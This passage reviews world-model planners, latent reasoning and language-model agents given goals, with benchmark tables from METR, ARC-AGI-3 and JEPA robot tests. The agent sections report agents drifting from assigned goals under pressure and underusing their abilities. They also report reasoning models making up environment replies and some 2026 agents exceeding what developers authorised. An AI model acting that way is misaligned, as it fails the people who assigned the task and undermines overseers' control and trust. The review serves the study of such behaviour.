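LeCun's machine would try different values of z for each question, predict the outcome of each and keep the best. None of these models does this. A program could sample several values from some of them and compare the answers, but it can do the same with written reasoning. So these experiments test whether latent reasoning is useful, but provide little evidence about LeCun's kind of search.

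Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TYLER*, provide one of the better comparisons with ordinary models. Their model mostly reasons in words, but it can also write one of three special tokens, which makes an added module compute four or eight vectors and insert them into the text. One kind of token is meant for overall planning, another for keeping track of the current state and the third for reusable procedures. The experimenters trained this model and its rivals on the same 15,000 mathematics problems and tested them on school mathematics, competition mathematics, science and theorems:

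| Training | Average accuracy, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) | Average accuracy, Qwen3 (4 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, written reasoning | 41.5% | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 49.2% | 54.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 50.4% | 62.7% |
| TYLER | 56.0% | 65.8% |

TYLER scores more than 14 points higher than the original SmolLM3, but a baseline trained with reinforcement learning and no latent vectors achieves about nine points of that gain. TYLER's lead over that baseline, the fairer comparison, is 5.6 points with SmolLM3 and 3.1 with Qwen3. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the vectors, because TYLER also has extra trainable parts and an additional training stage.

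The results so far depend heavily on the task. Latent vectors do well on small graph problems, where it helps to follow many branches at once. On school mathematics, written reasoning is usually at least as accurate but slower. The models with latent reasoning steps whose scores are reported here all have at most four billion weights, and the differences may not be the same in a model a hundred times larger.

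Even if models with latent reasoning clearly performed better, that would not show that a latent variable is necessary. The original path-star task was the best candidate for a task that ordinary training can't handle. Models stayed at chance on it after 200,000 examples, but reversing the answers was enough for them to solve it.

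## Specifying a goal at run time: requirements and designs

The path-star models received a goal in every prompt, yet they did no better than guessing at the one step that depended on it. DeepSeek-R1 also received its planning goals in prompts and reached 157 of them. A prompt can easily give a trained model a goal, so the hard part is getting the model to act on it. LeCun's machine would search for actions that minimise an objective function set by the goal, whereas a language model takes the goal as part of its input. Engineers have built robot controllers of both kinds. Both can take on new goals but have different weaknesses, and some planners from 2026 combine them.

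### What a new goal requires

LeCun describes modules, and the robotics papers mostly deal with one problem at a time, so the following list of requirements is a new synthesis. Most items have a counterpart in at least one of these works.

1. Represent the goal. Something inside the system has to differ when the goal differs. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, use the encoding of a photograph that shows the desired outcome.
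2. Judge states against the goal. LeCun's cost module does this by giving each predicted state a number. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, warn that such a number may not reflect how close an outcome is to the goal.
3. Choose actions by that judgement. This is the job of LeCun's actor.
4. Keep the goal for as long as the task lasts. In V-JEPA 2, the planning program supplies the same encoded photograph to every search, so the network has nothing to remember. A language-model agent has only its text and activations to keep the goal in, and it sometimes loses it.
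5. Revise the goal when the user changes it or when it proves impossible. LeCun assigns this to the configurator.
6. Form subgoals when the goal is too far away to reach directly. This is also the configurator's job.

A thermostat meets most of these requirements for a single kind of goal, a temperature, so accepting a new setting is not impressive in itself. The range of goals a system can take on matters more, as does how far those goals can differ from the ones in its training. None of the six requirements includes an explicit latent variable. A system might need one to meet them, but showing this would require evidence, because it doesn't follow from what a goal is.

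### Stacking blocks with a goal that changes

In the earlier three-block example, C starts on A, while A and B are on the table, and the user wants A on B and B on C. After four actions, B is on C and A is alone on the table. The user now asks for the reverse tower, with C on B and B on A.

In the first design, a planner minimises a cost. Suppose that cost(s, g) is the number of facts in the goal g that are false in the state s. The planner looks for

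a₁, …, aₙ that minimise cost(sₙ, g), where s₁ = f(s₀, a₁), s₂ = f(s₁, a₂), and so on

Here s₀ is the present state and f is the world model. LeCun's version adds up the costs of all the predicted states, but the robot planners described below mostly score the final one. Here is what a planner would find if it looked two actions ahead at the moment when the goal changes:

| Next two actions | Cost under the old goal | Cost under the new goal |
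|---|---|---|
| Pick up A, stack it on B | 0 | 2 |
| Unstack B from C, put it on the table | 2 | 2 |
| Unstack B from C, stack it on A | 2 | 1 |

Replacing g alone changes the planner's choice from the first row to the last. The world model and the search procedure stay the same, because the effect of unstacking B doesn't depend on what the user wants.

However, looking two actions ahead would have failed at the start of the original task. Stacking B on C first lowers the cost from 2 to 1 but leaves A stuck at the bottom of the tower. The correct first move is to take C off A and put it down, which leaves the cost at 2. Roboticists call such a task non-greedy because the planner has to pass up an immediate improvement to reach the goal.

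In the second design, a network computes P(action | state, goal) directly. The user adds a sentence about the new tower to the prompt, and the network calculates new probabilities for the next action. If it has trained on enough block problems, "unstack B from C" should have the highest probability. The network does not have to predict the action's result, although a reasoning model may do so in writing.

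The old goal is still in the prompt, so the network must have learned that a later instruction overrides an earlier one. The cost-based planner avoids this problem by replacing the old goal with the new one, but this can also discard instructions that should still apply. For example, if the user had also said at the beginning to keep the blocks away from the edge of the table, that request should still apply to the new tower, and a model that reads the whole conversation can take it into account.

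### What a conditioned model learns

One way to train the second kind of system is hindsight relabelling. The trainers take a recording of someone moving objects and treat its final state as though it had been the goal. The network then learns which actions tended to come before which outcomes.

Suppose there are 100 recordings that pass through the state with B on C and A on the table. In 80 of them the operator picks up A next, and in 20 the operator unstacks B. The reverse tower eventually results in 8 of the first group and 18 of the second. Bayes' rule gives

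P(action | goal) ∝ P(goal | action) × P(action)

| Next action | P(action) | P(goal given action) | Product | P(action given goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Unstack B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Of the 26 recordings that end in the reverse tower, 18 (69%) begin by unstacking B. A model that imitates the recordings without regard to the goal would succeed 26% of the time. A model that samples its action from the last column would succeed about 65% of the time (0.31 × 0.1 + 0.69 × 0.9). A search for the action with the best chance of success would always unstack B and succeed 90% of the time.

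If the conditioned model always takes its most probable action, it chooses the same action as the search, but only because the better action isn't too rare in the data. Unstacking B is nine times as likely to succeed as the other action and a quarter as common. If operators had unstacked B in only 5 recordings out of 100, it would be one nineteenth as common and its probability given the goal would be 0.32, so the model would choose the wrong action. When all actions are equally common in the data, conditioning and search rank them in the same order.

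The two designs are the ends of a scale:

P(action) × P(goal | action)^β

With β = 0, the formula gives the habits in the data, and with β = 1 it gives ordinary conditioning. With β = 2, the probability of unstacking B rises to 95%, and as β grows further the choice approaches that of a pure search. If the energy of an action is −log P(goal | action), this is the same β that determined how strongly LeCun's formula favoured low energies. Trainers can increase β in stages by letting the conditioned model act, keeping the attempts that reached the goal and training on those. Here, one round would raise the probability from 69% to 95%.

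The figures also depend on what the operators did later. If they usually dropped B after unstacking it, the 0.9 would be much lower, and the conditioned model would avoid an action that is good for a more careful operator. A planner with a world model can instead assume that it will carry out its own best continuation.

### Goals and actions outside the data

If no recording ends in the reverse tower, both products in the table are zero and the formula gives no answer. A trained network will still output something, based on similar goals it has seen. This worked well in many of the planning tests, but it isn't guaranteed to. An action that never occurs in the data is a separate problem, because a prior of zero stays zero however useful the action would be.

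Robots show both problems. π0 and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports that both models missed an object and did not try to grasp it again, because their training data had no examples of reopening the gripper after a failed grasp. In separate tests, π0.5 succeeded in 53% of trials when told to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, but in none when told only to lift one. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) suspect in *RoboJEPA* that the cause is the verb "lift", which is rare in the recordings used to fine-tune the model. If so, the model could perform most of the movement but did not connect it with that instruction.

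A cost-based planner must first learn what its actions do, and it can then recombine them to reach a goal that nobody in the data pursued. This is the best argument for LeCun's design. But a learned world model also makes mistakes in situations unlike its training data, and the planner's search may lead to those situations.

### Task representations created by prompts

If a prompt can set a task, the task should leave a trace in the model's activations. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for this trace in prompts that show a task by example. A prompt might list "hot, cold" and "big, small" and then give "fast", and the model must infer that it should name the opposite. They used causal mediation analysis, which intervenes on one component at a time. Across a wide range of tasks, they found that a small number of attention heads carried a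 compact representation of the task, which they called a function vector.

Adding these vectors to the model's activations on other texts made the model perform the task, even when those texts contained no examples and looked nothing like the original prompts. Since those texts didn't mention the task, the model can't have gotten it from them. The effects were strongest in the middle layers.

Todd and colleagues found that the vectors often contain information about the set of possible outputs, but that this information alone was not enough to reconstruct the vectors. This suggests that a vector for naming capitals, for example, does more than make city names in general more likely. To some extent, they could also add vectors together to trigger a new, more complex task. This matters for unfamiliar goals because a model that can combine tasks doesn't need to have trained on every combination.

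Other researchers developed a similar account at about the same time, using the name "task vectors". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reviews this work and applies it to the harder case of negation. It constructs a function vector for understanding negated sentences and tests whether the vector also works on ones the model has not seen.

A function vector does part of what LeCun wanted from the configurator, since it changes which function a fixed network computes. It also fits his suggestion that extra input tokens could configure the network. However, naming an opposite takes one step, while stacking blocks requires comparing each new state with the goal. These experiments do not show that a model makes such comparisons. They provide good evidence that models meet the first requirement, representing the task, but little evidence that they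 meet the other five.

### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

V-JEPA 2 is the best-known working example of the cost-based design, and LeCun is one of its authors. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, by having it predict the representations of hidden patches. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The predictor learned to predict the encoding of the next frame from the frames, arm positions and actions so far. The recordings had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded.

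To set a goal, someone supplies a photograph of the desired outcome. If z is the encoding of the current camera image, s the position of the arm and z_g the encoding of the photograph, the energy of a sequence of actions is

E(a₁, …, aₙ) = ‖P(a₁, …, aₙ; s, z) − z_g‖₁

P is the predicted encoding after the last action, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two encodings. The planner minimises this energy with the cross-entropy method:

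1. It draws random actions from a bell curve.
2. The world model predicts where each would lead, and the planner keeps those with the lowest energy.
3. It centres a new bell curve on the ones it kept, adjusts the width to their spread, and repeats.

Suppose the arm should move 10 cm to the right and the first six samples are −8, −3, 1, 4, 7 and 9 cm. If the predictions are accurate, the best three are 4, 7 and 9, so the next round centres on about 6.7 cm. After the last round, the robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again. Replanning makes up for some of the model's errors. In one case, the energy was lowest at about half the correct distance, though in the right direction.

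Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that takes a goal image as input and outputs actions without a search. They had fine-tuned Octo on robot recordings with hindsight relabelling, so this is a direct contest between the two designs:

| Task | Octo (conditioned on the image) | V-JEPA 2-AC (search) |
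|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Search did as well or better on every task. But the systems also differ in their encoders and training data, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from searching. The success rates are based on ten trials each in the two laboratories. The experimenters tried several camera positions by hand before they settled on one that worked.

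In a comparison of planning times, the planner looked only one action ahead and considered 800 samples in each of ten rounds, which took 16 seconds per action. The same procedure with Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples, and it never completed a pick-and-place task.

For picking and placing, planning a single action ahead isn't enough, so people supplied the subgoals. One photograph showed the arm grasping the object, a second showed the object near its destination and a third showed it in place. The program used the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four, but it didn't decide when to switch. The goal changed partway through the task without retraining, and the change worked as in the block example, by replacing one input to the cost.

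### Subgoals found by search

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) automates the choice of subgoals for V-JEPA 2-AC by adding a second world model, which predicts further ahead in larger steps. An encoder compresses each stretch of movements in the training data into four numbers, called a macro-action. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal image. The first state on the resulting path becomes the subgoal for the lower planner, which searches for individual movements. Both planners start again after every step.

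The experimenters gave each system only the final goal, as an image or in words:

| System | Goal | Place a cup | Place a box | Open or close a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | image | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0-FAST | words | 52% | 18% | not tested |
| π0.5 | words | 68% | 36% | not tested |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, one level | image | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, two levels | image | 70% | 60% | 70% |

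Without its hand-made subgoal photographs, V-JEPA 2-AC never placed the cup. Adding an upper level recovered most of the performance lost without them. This comparison is fairly well controlled, because the lower level has the same architecture and training data in both cases. Octo did better than the one-level planner on drawers, which shows that search alone was not enough. The results also give some support to conditioning on words, because π0.5 did about as well as the two-level planner with the cup, although π0.5 had trained on far more data.

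Results on simulated tasks were similar. In mazes that the systems had not seen in training, HIQL, a method that learns actions conditioned on the goal, reached the nearest goals 88% of the time. A one-level planner with a world model and a two-level planner that also used subgoals both reached them 100% of the time. For the most distant goals, HIQL succeeded 48% of the time, the one-level planner 44% and the two-level planner 83%. Planning with a world model therefore outperformed HIQL at long distances only when it used subgoals.

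LeCun had proposed that the upper levels be more abstract as well as slower. Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, built such a system in *H-JEPA* (2026). Each level has its own encoder and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. In a simulated maze where a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, the upper levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail about its legs, which move too fast to predict over long periods. A three-level planner reached the goal 73% of the time, compared with 18% for a single-level planner.

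Zhang and colleagues also tested whether abstraction helps by itself. They planned with the lowest level alone but measured the distance to the goal in the highest level's encoding. This succeeded 22% of the time, so most of the improvement to 73% came from planning in stages. The abstract encoding still seems useful, because the distance to the goal falls steadily along the corridors at higher levels, while at the lowest level it is almost the same everywhere except close to the goal.

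Adding levels did not always help. A fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%, and a third hurt performance on the task of pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to train that level. In the two manipulation tasks, the upper levels hardly became more abstract.

### Whether these planners have latent variables

Papers on these systems often use the word "latent", usually for the encoded camera image. The encoder computes this from the picture, so it is a hidden activation in the terms used so far. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor takes in encoded frames, arm positions and actions, and returns one prediction. It has no variable z for what the picture doesn't determine, such as whether a ball will roll left or right after a push.

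The same holds for RoboJEPA. Zholus and colleagues describe its largest model, which has eight billion weights, as deterministic and as the largest JEPA predictor so far. *VJEPA* (2026) says existing JEPA world models do not address uncertainty over future states, and proposes a version that predicts a probability distribution. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have verified this version only in theory and in toy experiments. So the planners closest to LeCun's machine leave out the component he criticised language models for lacking, but they still take on goals at run time.

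A defender could reply that the actions are the latent variables, since LeCun sees no conceptual difference between the two. By this definition, V-JEPA 2 does have an explicit latent variable. But then every program that searches among actions has one too, including a language model that writes down a possible move in its chain of thought, finds that the move fails and tries another.

Macro-actions are a stronger case. They are abstract and low-dimensional, and the planner infers them by minimising an energy, much as LeCun wanted. They also worked better than hand-made summaries of the same movements. This is good evidence that something like his latent variable is useful for planning, but it doesn't show that one is necessary. RoboJEPA has no macro-actions, yet its largest model picked up and placed objects in 27% of trials, given only the final image. Macro-actions also represent what the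 robot might do, not the different readings of an ambiguous picture.

### The danger of searching too hard

A planner that minimises a predicted cost will find good actions, but also actions that the world model wrongly predicts to be good. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CriticJEPA* by resetting a simulator to the same state and carrying out the plans an H-JEPA planner had found. Over the first ten rounds of optimisation, the real distance from the subgoal fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 rounds it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling, and the gap between the two had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

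The world model was also poor at choosing among the results. Given eight plans that each came from a long search, it picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues had also trained a network with hindsight relabelling to propose actions for a given goal, and among eight of that network's plans, the world model picked the best one 22% of the time. The difference makes sense because the long search had selected for plans whose faults the world model could not detect.

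Their solution combines the two designs. The conditioned network proposes plans, and the world model predicts their outcomes and selects one. With 100 proposals and no further optimisation, the real distance fell to 20.2, lower than after any amount of the original search. In terms of the earlier formula, the prior keeps the planner near actions that people or robots have taken, and the cost corrects the prior when common actions aren't the best. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) similarly replaces repeated optimisation with a single round of learned proposals.

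LeCun anticipated some of this in 2022, when he suggested that a fast policy could supply the starting point for a slower search. The arrangement also resembles systems in which a language model writes candidate plans and a checker evaluates them, but a checker for Blocksworld uses the exact rules, whereas a learned world model can be wrong.

The cost function must also measure what determines success at the task. Hu and colleagues point out that success in moving an object depends on its position and orientation, but training doesn't guarantee that these dominate the distance between two encodings. One remedy is to represent a scene as a set of objects. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) does this and reports an overall success rate of 86.1% on robot-arm tasks with visual goals, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2.

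### What remains of the configurator

In LeCun's proposal, the total cost is a weighted sum:

cost(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The terms ICᵢ are built-in drives that training cannot change, such as avoiding damage. The terms TCⱼ are learned predictions of future cost. Setting the weights uᵢ and vⱼ is one of the configurator's jobs. The planners of 2025 and 2026 divide its jobs up differently:

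| Job of the configurator | What does it in the recent planners |
|---|---|
| Turn a request into a goal | A person supplies an image |
| Balance several costs | Almost nothing; the main cost is the distance to the goal |
| Adjust perception and the world model to the task | Nothing; they stay the same for every task |
| Find subgoals | A person in V-JEPA 2, an upper-level search in the hierarchical planners |
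| Decide when to move to the next subgoal | A fixed timetable in V-JEPA 2, constant replanning in the two-level version |

The clearest progress is on subgoals, but the upper world model for the robot arm learned from stretches of at most four seconds, much shorter than a task such as cooking a meal. H-JEPA's levels use fixed time steps, although real subtasks vary in length, and Zhang and colleagues name variable durations as future work. They have not yet tested H-JEPA on a physical robot that acts and replans. For real recordings, they compared each planned path with the one a human operator took.

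*FF-JEPA* (2026) finds subgoals without a goal image by learning from successful demonstrations which state usually comes next. This avoids the upper-level search but brings back the dependence on training data, since someone has to demonstrate the task first.

Images are also a limited way to express goals. A photograph specifies far more than the user cares about, such as the exact position of the arm, and it can't easily express "any of the red cups" or "don't spill anything on the way", which words can. Assran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all leave goals in words to future work. This is a notable gap because LeCun originally complained that nobody could specify goals to language models. In the RoboJEPA experiments, Zholus and colleagues made each goal image by moving the robot through a set motion and placing the object in its gripper by hand, so they had to arrange the scene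 as if the robot had already lifted the object before they could ask it to do so.

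## Observations of language-model agents given goals

A user can give a language model a goal by typing a request such as "Find out why this program crashes and fix it." An agent is a system that carries out such a request over many steps by acting on a computer and reading the results. Tests show that agents can use a goal stated in words to guide work that takes people many hours. They also show that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026, can work out the aim of an unfamiliar game. But in other tests, agents have dropped their goal under pressure or done less to reach it than they could have.

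### How an agent works

Developers build an agent by putting an ordinary program, a scaffold or harness, around a language model. The developer writes a system prompt, a text at the start of the model's input that states the goal and lists the available tools, such as a web search or a way to run code. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It sends the model the goal and a record of everything so far.
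2. The model writes some reasoning and names an action, such as running a test.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record.

The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or the program reaches a limit on time or tokens.

The model's weights stay fixed during a run, so it can use at step 50 what it found at step 10 only if that information is in its input. A long record eventually exceeds what the model can take in. The program may then drop the oldest entries, keep only notes the model wrote, or replace the record with a summary, which developers call compaction. These methods can easily lose the reasons an earlier attempt failed, although the sentence stating the goal is easy to keep. The program helps to keep the goal, but the model still has to meet the other requirements for a run-time goal, which are judging progress, choosing actions and forming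 subgoals.

### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR measures the difficulty of the tasks agents can complete by how long those tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. It uses over a hundred tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

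In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nine months later. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the true horizon of this last model is unknown.

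These hours measure how long a task takes a person, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster. The results still count against LeCun's claim about goals, because each task states a different goal in words. The long tasks also can't be split into independent pieces. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones. An agent that lost its goal or its record of earlier attempts would usually fail at such tasks.

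An agent with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do every 12-hour job, because horizons are measured on tasks with precisely defined success criteria, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If independent errors at each token caused the failures, as in LeCun's formula for how they accumulate, tasks of similar length should have had more similar success rates.

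### Games without instructions

METR's tasks specify what the agent has to achieve. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation introduced a set of small computer games, or environments, in which the player has to work out the goal. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player may have up to five keys, an undo key and the option to click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A player might press a key, see a block slide to the left, and discover after more experiments that the level ends when two shapes match. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

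Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it the first time they saw it. The first level is deliberately easy. In one game, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts.

The system prompt describes the task as a game and includes the sentence "Your goal is to win," but it doesn't specify which arrangement of the grid counts as winning. The model has to infer that from what it sees, which takes more than reading a goal in a prompt but less than choosing a goal of its own. Inferring a hidden fact like this is the kind of problem LeCun wants latent variables for.

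The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with a fairly good human player. If the human needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap for models that beat the human. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the levels in a five-level game have weights of 1 to 5. A model that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%, for the game. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning does not lower the score.

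When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported these results on games that the public can't see:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
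| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness passes on only the notes the model chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long records. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is the fairer measure of progress.

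ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. The games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most situations outside a game. A developer could also train a model on many similar games, which would leave it less to discover while playing. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. ARC Prize made the hidden games different from the public ones to reduce this risk.

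### Memory and tools outside the model

At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points more with the adapter than without it, although its weights were the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why memory matters so much. The harness that ARC Prize then used discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and compacting the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

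OpenAI has an interest in better scores for its models, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the same conclusion. A model that has worked out what a game requires may still need a program to preserve that conclusion. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games with both settings on, while Astra scored 62.7% on the harder hidden games without them. The experiments also don't show how much of the gain comes from retained reasoning and how much from compaction, because the harnesses differ in both.

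The notes Astra wrote while playing on the Standard harness give some idea of what it needs to remember. ARC Prize describes a shorthand that Astra made up as it played. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Other notes list, in order, the next few changes to make. These notes are latent variables if written reasoning counts as one.

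A harness can provide much more than memory. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had built this harness around three of the public games, so they deserve some of the credit for its successes.

In another test, Astra could write and run code. It wrote search programs, planners and models of each game's rules. In one maze game, it started with a program for navigation and later added others for combat and moving guards. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This is explicit search with an explicit world model, much as LeCun recommends, except that a language model wrote both. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a similar system, Tycho, which can use a separate builder to turn its understanding of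 a game into a runnable world model for planning. Its developers report a score of 100% on the public games.

### Goal drift

Other experiments have tested whether agents keep a goal under pressure to adopt another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The stocks that served this goal were different from the profitable ones, so the agent had to choose between them. Some agents then received news articles and emails favouring the other goal, but they were never told to change goals.

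The drift score is how far this pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent spends on the right stocks, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift was much lower with a firmer prompt, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other.

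Agents had a harder time when they had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch back in 240 runs, even when it had spent 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens on profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents more often failed to sell the wrong stocks they already held than bought new ones.

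To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction was not the main cause. When they instead filled the phase with meaningless replies in the agent's name, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, as one might expect from models trained to continue text. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so the evidence is tentative.

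Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the firmer kind of prompt, and models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly drifted over 30 steps. When models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, while Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction.

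Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when the goal changes midway. After an agent had spent 15 steps maximising profit, they changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions and ran ten more steps. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned in writing before acting. The old instruction was gone from the prompt, but the record of 15 steps spent following it remained, and this seems to have been enough to keep some agents on the old goal.

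An agent can drift from its goal without having forgotten it. Arike and colleagues found that the most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. Menon and colleagues simulated an emergency department in which the agent's goal was to put insured patients first, but it was under pressure to treat the sickest first. An agent that yields to that pressure may be weighing its training against its prompt. Most of the newer models nevertheless kept to the stated goal or returned to it, and they showed less inherited drift than in the trading simulation, so the results depend a good deal on the setting.

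### Goal-directedness

Agents may also keep a goal and still do less than they could to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within the agent's abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the agent made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose an agent has to build a tall tower, and random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm. If the agent's measuring skill should allow a tower of 18 cm but it builds one of 17 cm, it scores 2/3. The score doesn't depend on the 19 cm that a more skilful agent might have reached, because it is meant to separate failing to use an ability from lacking it.

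Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, the agent had three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements would reduce it to 0.2 cm.

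Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, then built without measuring again. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, so they must have been too high. No model clearly scored as fully goal-directed on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

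The length of the input did not explain the shortfall. One possible cause is training that rewards short answers or quick completion, which would compete with the goal in the prompt. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the experimenters left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds probes of an agent's activations to tests of this kind. Its agent handled intermediate goals and task changes that did not affect difficulty, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

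Some agents in 2026 also exceeded what their developers had authorised while pursuing an assigned task, so giving an agent a goal does not also tell it the limits on pursuing that goal.

### What working agents cannot settle

OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's full design. In July it said that its models write private reasoning messages before they reply. This sounds like an ordinary chain of thought, but nobody outside the company can check what else the system contains. If Astra has a designed latent variable, its success does not refute the claim that one is necessary, so DeepSeek-R1's planning results are better evidence on that point. ARC Prize did not give tools to the models it tested, but the *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that they might have used tools of their own behind the developer's interface.

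METR's horizons also depend on the scaffold, which its testers choose for each model and adjust on practice tasks before the main test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. An experimenter could partly separate the effects of the model and the scaffold by running several models in several scaffolds.

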